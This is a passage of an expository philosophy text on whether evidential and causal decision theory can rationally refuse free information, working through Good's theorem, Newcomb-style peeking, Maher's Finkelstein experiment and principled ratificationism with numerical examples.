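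The figures depend on how John should reason when he does not know what time it is. On one view, when he sees red now, he learns only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then about 0.84 whether he pays or not, so he keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this complication by using a second coin to make one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. The figures of 0.9 and 0.867 are for that version. They add that Eells's defence does not help, because the correlation depends on what John actually chooses and not on any feeling beforehand. They concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict.

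Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, would reserve the word "ostrich" for a theory that tells people to manipulate their beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but their argument does not depend on the word. Their example is a serious difficulty for anyone who defends EDT by its results. It supports the first premise less directly, because the light John tampers with would not have informed any decision about torture.

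### Making the act depend on the answer

A third reply is that the first premise misidentifies what is valuable about information. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a principle they call Conditionality, which says that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. She need not learn the answer. For example, she might program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of silver and on tails if it is not. She may also choose to do the same thing whatever the answer, so she keeps all her original options, and the best option on the expanded list must be at least as good as the best of the original ones. The proof requires only that she can rank her options consistently.

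Looking usually lets an agent make her act depend on the answer. Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if choosing after learning the answer always leads to the same result as choosing in advance what to do for each answer. Ahmed and Salow show that this assumption fails for some risk-averse agents. It also fails for an agent who follows EDT and is offered a peek. If she chose in advance, she would settle on one box whether it is full or empty, but after looking she takes both. She refuses to peek because peeking would replace her preferred plan with a worse one, so her refusal is compatible with wanting her act to depend on the contents of the box. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, defends a similar principle for resolute agents, who are certain to carry out the plan that looked best beforehand, but sets aside cases in which acts and states are correlated.

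In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2018), Everitt, Leike and Hutter distinguish two ways to extend EDT to a series of choices. The agent can treat only her next act as evidence, or she can treat her whole policy as evidence, including what she would do after each observation. In their "Newcomb with Looking" problem, the predictor is 99% accurate and looking is not itself evidence of anything.

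| Policy | Value if only the next act is evidence | Value if the whole policy is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Take one box without looking | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both without looking | $11,000 | $11,000 |

If only the agent's next act counts as evidence, looking leaves the chance of the million at one half, and her choice after looking gives her no evidence about whether it is there. If her whole policy counts, planning to take one box is evidence that the million is there even if she looks first, so looking would not lower her expected payoff. She still refuses to look in both cases. Everitt and colleagues allow her only policies that she would still want to follow at each step, and after looking she would rather take both boxes for the extra $1,000. To look without loss, she would have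 to control her later choices as well as evaluate them differently.

John could also use such control. Before the first light, he gives torture a probability of 0.5 whether he plans to pay or not, so he would gladly bind himself not to pay.

The patient who regards taking a test as bad news, by contrast, does want her treatment to depend on whether she is ill. Suppose a clinic already has a sample of her blood and offers to treat her only if she is ill, and that accepting is no evidence about her health. The offer is worth 0.1 × (−81) = −8.1 to her, which is better than the −9 she expects from treatment without a test. But if she has to request the test herself, the request is bad news before she makes any further choice, and no promise about treatment can undo that. The proof of Conditionality assumes her old options keep their value when she moves to the longer list, and here they do not.

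Evaluating whole policies can create new refusals. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and a doctor can test for it and remove it for a fee. An agent who treats only her next act as evidence goes to the doctor, but one who treats her whole policy as evidence stays at home, because she would not pet a kitten if she met one and so concludes that she is probably healthy.

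## When causal decision theory also refuses free information

Skyrms argued that agents who follow CDT, unlike those who follow EDT, never refuse free information. The argument is simplest for Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, which uses the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to do A, outcome O would follow". In Savage's framework, this conditional is true in exactly the states in which A results in O. Gibbard and Harper's formula is therefore equivalent to Savage's, and Good's theorem holds for both.

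Other versions of CDT allow for chance, so that an act and a state together settle only how likely each outcome is. Skyrms therefore expands the causal formula:

**U(A)** = Σₖ Pr(K) Σₒ Pr(O | A & K) U(O & A & K),

where Σₒ adds up over the outcomes. The inner sum replaces Savage's U(A & K). Good's algebra still works if the inner sum stays the same whatever the agent observes, and two conditions are enough to ensure this:

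- U(O & A & K & e) = U(O & A & K). The result e does not change the value of any outcome.
- Pr(O | A & K & e) = Pr(O | A & K). Given the act and the state, the result does not change the chance of any outcome.

Spoiling the end of a novel violates the first condition. The second can fail when the states are too coarse. Suppose an agent is betting on a coin and one of her states is "the coin favours heads". Watching a few tosses would tell her how strongly it favours heads, which changes the chance of winning within that state. She can fix this by using a separate state for each possible bias. Skyrms holds that a correct application of CDT always uses fine enough states, and concludes that Good's theorem holds for CDT in its most general form.

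### When looking is evidence

Like Good, Skyrms writes the agent's later probability for a state as Pr(K | e). But by then she will know that she looked (L) as well as what she saw (e), so her probability will be Pr(K | L & e). The difference is harmless unless looking is a symptomatic act. If it is, her later probabilities average to Pr(K | L), while CDT evaluates looking with Pr(K).

Maher showed in 1990 that CDT can recommend against a free observation. In *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), he gives four conditions that together rule this out. The evidence must be free, the agent must now trust the probabilities she would have after seeing it, and she must have coherent probabilities and maximize expected utility whenever she makes a choice. The fourth condition, which Skyrms did not state, is that the decision to gather the evidence is not symptomatic.

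To see what happens without it, let Aₑ be the act she will choose after seeing e, which is the act with the highest value of Σₖ Pr(K | L & e) U(A & K). Before she looks, CDT values looking at

**U(L)** = Σₖ Pr(K) Σₑ Pr(e | L & K) U(Aₑ & K).

She will choose Aₑ using probabilities that take account of what her looking indicates. She now evaluates that choice without taking account of this, so she may expect to choose badly by her present standards.

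In an invented example, an agent is offered a bet that wins 1 or loses 1.2, and she can look before deciding, though the look reveals nothing. Her probability of winning is 0.6 given that she looks and 0.4 given that she does not, although looking has no effect on the bet. She thinks she is equally likely to look or not, so her overall probability of winning is 0.5.

If she looks, she will then value the bet at 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.12 and take it. If she does not look, she will value it at 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.2 = −0.32 and decline, which is worth 0. Before she decides whether to look, under CDT she values the bet she would make after looking at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.1, so she refuses to look. Under EDT, looking is worth 0.12, so an agent who follows EDT looks.

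CDT can also recommend against a look that would improve the agent's later choice. Suppose that looking has a 0.8 chance of putting her probability of winning at 0.62 and a 0.2 chance of putting it at 0.52. These average to 0.6, as they should. She would bet in the first case and decline in the second, which by her later standards is better than always betting. CDT still assigns looking a value of about −0.04.

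CDT's recommendation also depends on how confident the agent is that she will look. In the original example, her overall probability of winning rises with that confidence. Once her confidence exceeds about 73%, CDT assigns the later bet a positive value and recommends looking.

In this example, people who look gain 0.12 on average and people who refuse gain nothing, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument now counts against CDT. A causal decision theorist can give the same reply as before, that people who refuse mostly face losing bets and would have lost 0.32 on average if they had looked and then bet.

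### Finkelstein's experiment

Maher's own example, which Dziurosz-Serafinowicz retells in simplified form, is a psychology experiment run by a Professor Finkelstein. A black box and a white box each contain a quarter. You may bet that the quarter in the black box is heads up. If you win, you get both coins, and if you lose, you pay $1. You may look in the white box first. Finkelstein has predicted whether you will look, and if he predicted that you would, he left the black box's quarter heads up.

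Dziurosz-Serafinowicz counts winning as 1 and losing as −2, and sets your initial probability of heads at 0.5. If the prediction is 60% reliable, your probability of heads given that you look is 0.6. Looking in the white box then moves it to 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability. You would bet only at 0.8. CDT values looking at about 0.083 and not looking at 0, so it recommends looking.

To produce a refusal, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz raises the reliability to 90% and calculates that looking is worth about −0.777. But the calculation still uses the later probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6 when they should now average 0.9. These figures are incoherent, because they imply that if you look and the black box's quarter is tails up, the probability of seeing the discouraging result is 3.

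The example is easily repaired by keeping the 90% reliability but making the white box uninformative about the black one. After looking, you would put heads at 0.9 and value the bet at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so you would take it. Beforehand, the value of that bet under CDT is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. You would decline the bet if you did not look, so under CDT you should not look, and should even pay up to 25 cents to avoid it. The same holds if the white box is informative, as long as nothing you might see would bring your probability of heads below two thirds, where the bet breaks even.

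The same arithmetic appears in an example from *Diachronic Rationality*, where refusing is plainly sensible. Maher imagines a drug that will make you certain how a coin will land, whatever the actual outcome. You can win $1 by betting correctly or lose $2 by betting wrongly. After taking the drug, you would bet with complete confidence but have only a 50% chance of winning, so your expected loss would be 50 cents. You should refuse the drug because you do not trust the opinion it would give you. In Finkelstein's experiment, you do trust your later opinion, since you already agree that if you look, the coin is 90% likely to be heads up. But CDT values your later bet as though the chance were 50%.

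### Control of later choices

In these examples, CDT recommends before the agent looks that she not bet afterwards, but it recommends betting once she has looked. Maher describes this as CDT recommending against its own later use. This conflict can affect choices other than whether to look. Maher finds that an agent who knows she will follow CDT later may even have reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

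In another invented example, the predictor is 90% accurate and the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the million being in the opaque box. After choosing, but before opening anything, she will be offered a bet that wins $1,000 if the opaque box is empty and loses $5,000 if it is full. If she takes both boxes, she will become 90% confident that the opaque box is empty, value the bet at $400 and accept it. If she takes one box, she will decline. By her probabilities before choosing, the bet is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $5,000 = −$2,000. Taking both boxes gains her $1,000 but leads her to accept a bet on which she expects to lose $2,000, so CDT favours taking one box.

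Maher adds, however, that CDT never recommends against free observation if the agent can control her later choices. She can look and then do whatever she would have chosen without looking. This plan is worth as much as not looking, because looking changes neither the state nor the value of any act, and CDT ignores what the act of looking indicates about the state. Her best plan that includes looking is therefore worth at least as much as not looking. In the betting example, she could look and resolve to decline, which is worth 0.

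This gives CDT a limited advantage over EDT. When taking a test is bad news for a patient, EDT counts that news against the test even if the patient can control their later choices, while CDT does not. But many agents cannot control what they will do later, and Maher's result applies to them even if they reason perfectly at every step.

### Requiring looking to be ratifiable

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz tries to remove these refusals without assuming such control. His proposal adds a restriction to CDT called principled ratificationism, which forbids any act that is not ratifiable when the agent values her options by CDT's formula. On the supposition that she looks, the value of an option X is

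**U(X | L)** = Σₖ Pr(K | L) U(X & K).

Looking is ratifiable if U(L | L) is at least as great as U(N | L), where N is not looking. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that it always is, under these assumptions:

- The agent trusts her later probabilities. If she supposes that she will come to have certain probabilities, those are her probabilities on that supposition.
- After the first choice, she is certain whether she looked.
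- The value of coming to have certain probabilities is the value of the act she will then choose.
- Looking is evidence about the state but does not affect it.
- Not looking is no evidence about the state.
- Whether she looked makes no difference to the value of any later act in any state.
- Her later acts are no evidence about the state.

She also foresees that she will choose the best act by her probabilities at the time. The proof is Good's, with every probability made conditional on looking. If A* is the act she would choose without looking, then

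U(L | L) = Σₑ Pr(e | L) maxₐ Σₖ Pr(K | L & e) U(A & K),

U(N | L) = Σₖ Pr(K | L) U(A\* & K) = Σₑ Pr(e | L) Σₖ Pr(K | L & e) U(A\* & K).

The last step is valid because her probabilities after looking average to Pr(K | L). For each result, the best act is at least as good as A*, so U(L | L) is at least U(N | L).

The assumption that not looking is no evidence is a problem because, if the agent's only options are to look or not and she gives both some probability, looking can raise the probability of heads only if not looking lowers it. The theorem still holds, since its proof does not require the assumption. But Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also uses the 60% version of Finkelstein's experiment to argue that not looking can fail to be ratifiable, and that argument does depend on the assumption. If the agent is equally likely to look or not, the probability of heads given that she does not look must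 be 0.4. With that probability, looking is worth about −0.033 and not looking is worth 0, so not looking is ratifiable after all.

The assumption that later acts are not evidence excludes Newcomb's problem. Even in that problem, though, an agent who follows CDT does not refuse the peek, since she will take both boxes whether she peeks or not.

In the invented betting example, both options are ratifiable:

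| | Before she decides | Supposing she looks | Supposing she does not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Look, then bet | −0.1 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| Don't look, then decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz infers that looking is always permissible. This inference requires every ratifiable act to be permissible, but principled ratificationism as stated only forbids unratifiable acts. If the agent used CDT's ordinary values to choose between the two ratifiable options here, she would again refuse to look, because refusing has a value of 0 and looking has a value of −0.1.

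Principled ratificationism also faces problems in other cases. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. You are fairly sure that you are not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. If you suppose that you press it, you are probably a psychopath, so refraining looks better. If you suppose that you refrain, you are probably not one, so pressing looks better. Neither act is ratifiable, so principled ratificationism forbids both, although refraining seems clearly better.

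An example from Skyrms shows that a unique ratifiable act can be a poor choice. You must pick one of three shells, and a very good predictor has already forecast your choice:

| Forecast | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | 10 cents | nothing | nothing |
| Shell 2 | nothing | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | nothing | $200 | $20 |

If you suppose that you pick shell 2, shell 3 looks better, and vice versa. Only shell 1 is ratifiable, so principled ratificationism requires you to take 10 cents, though people who pick shell 2 or shell 3 usually get $10 or $20.

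Philosophers have developed other versions of ratificationism, partly to avoid dilemmas like Egan's. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves open whether these versions always permit looking. The betting example shows that a version that ranks ratifiable acts by CDT's ordinary values does not always permit it.
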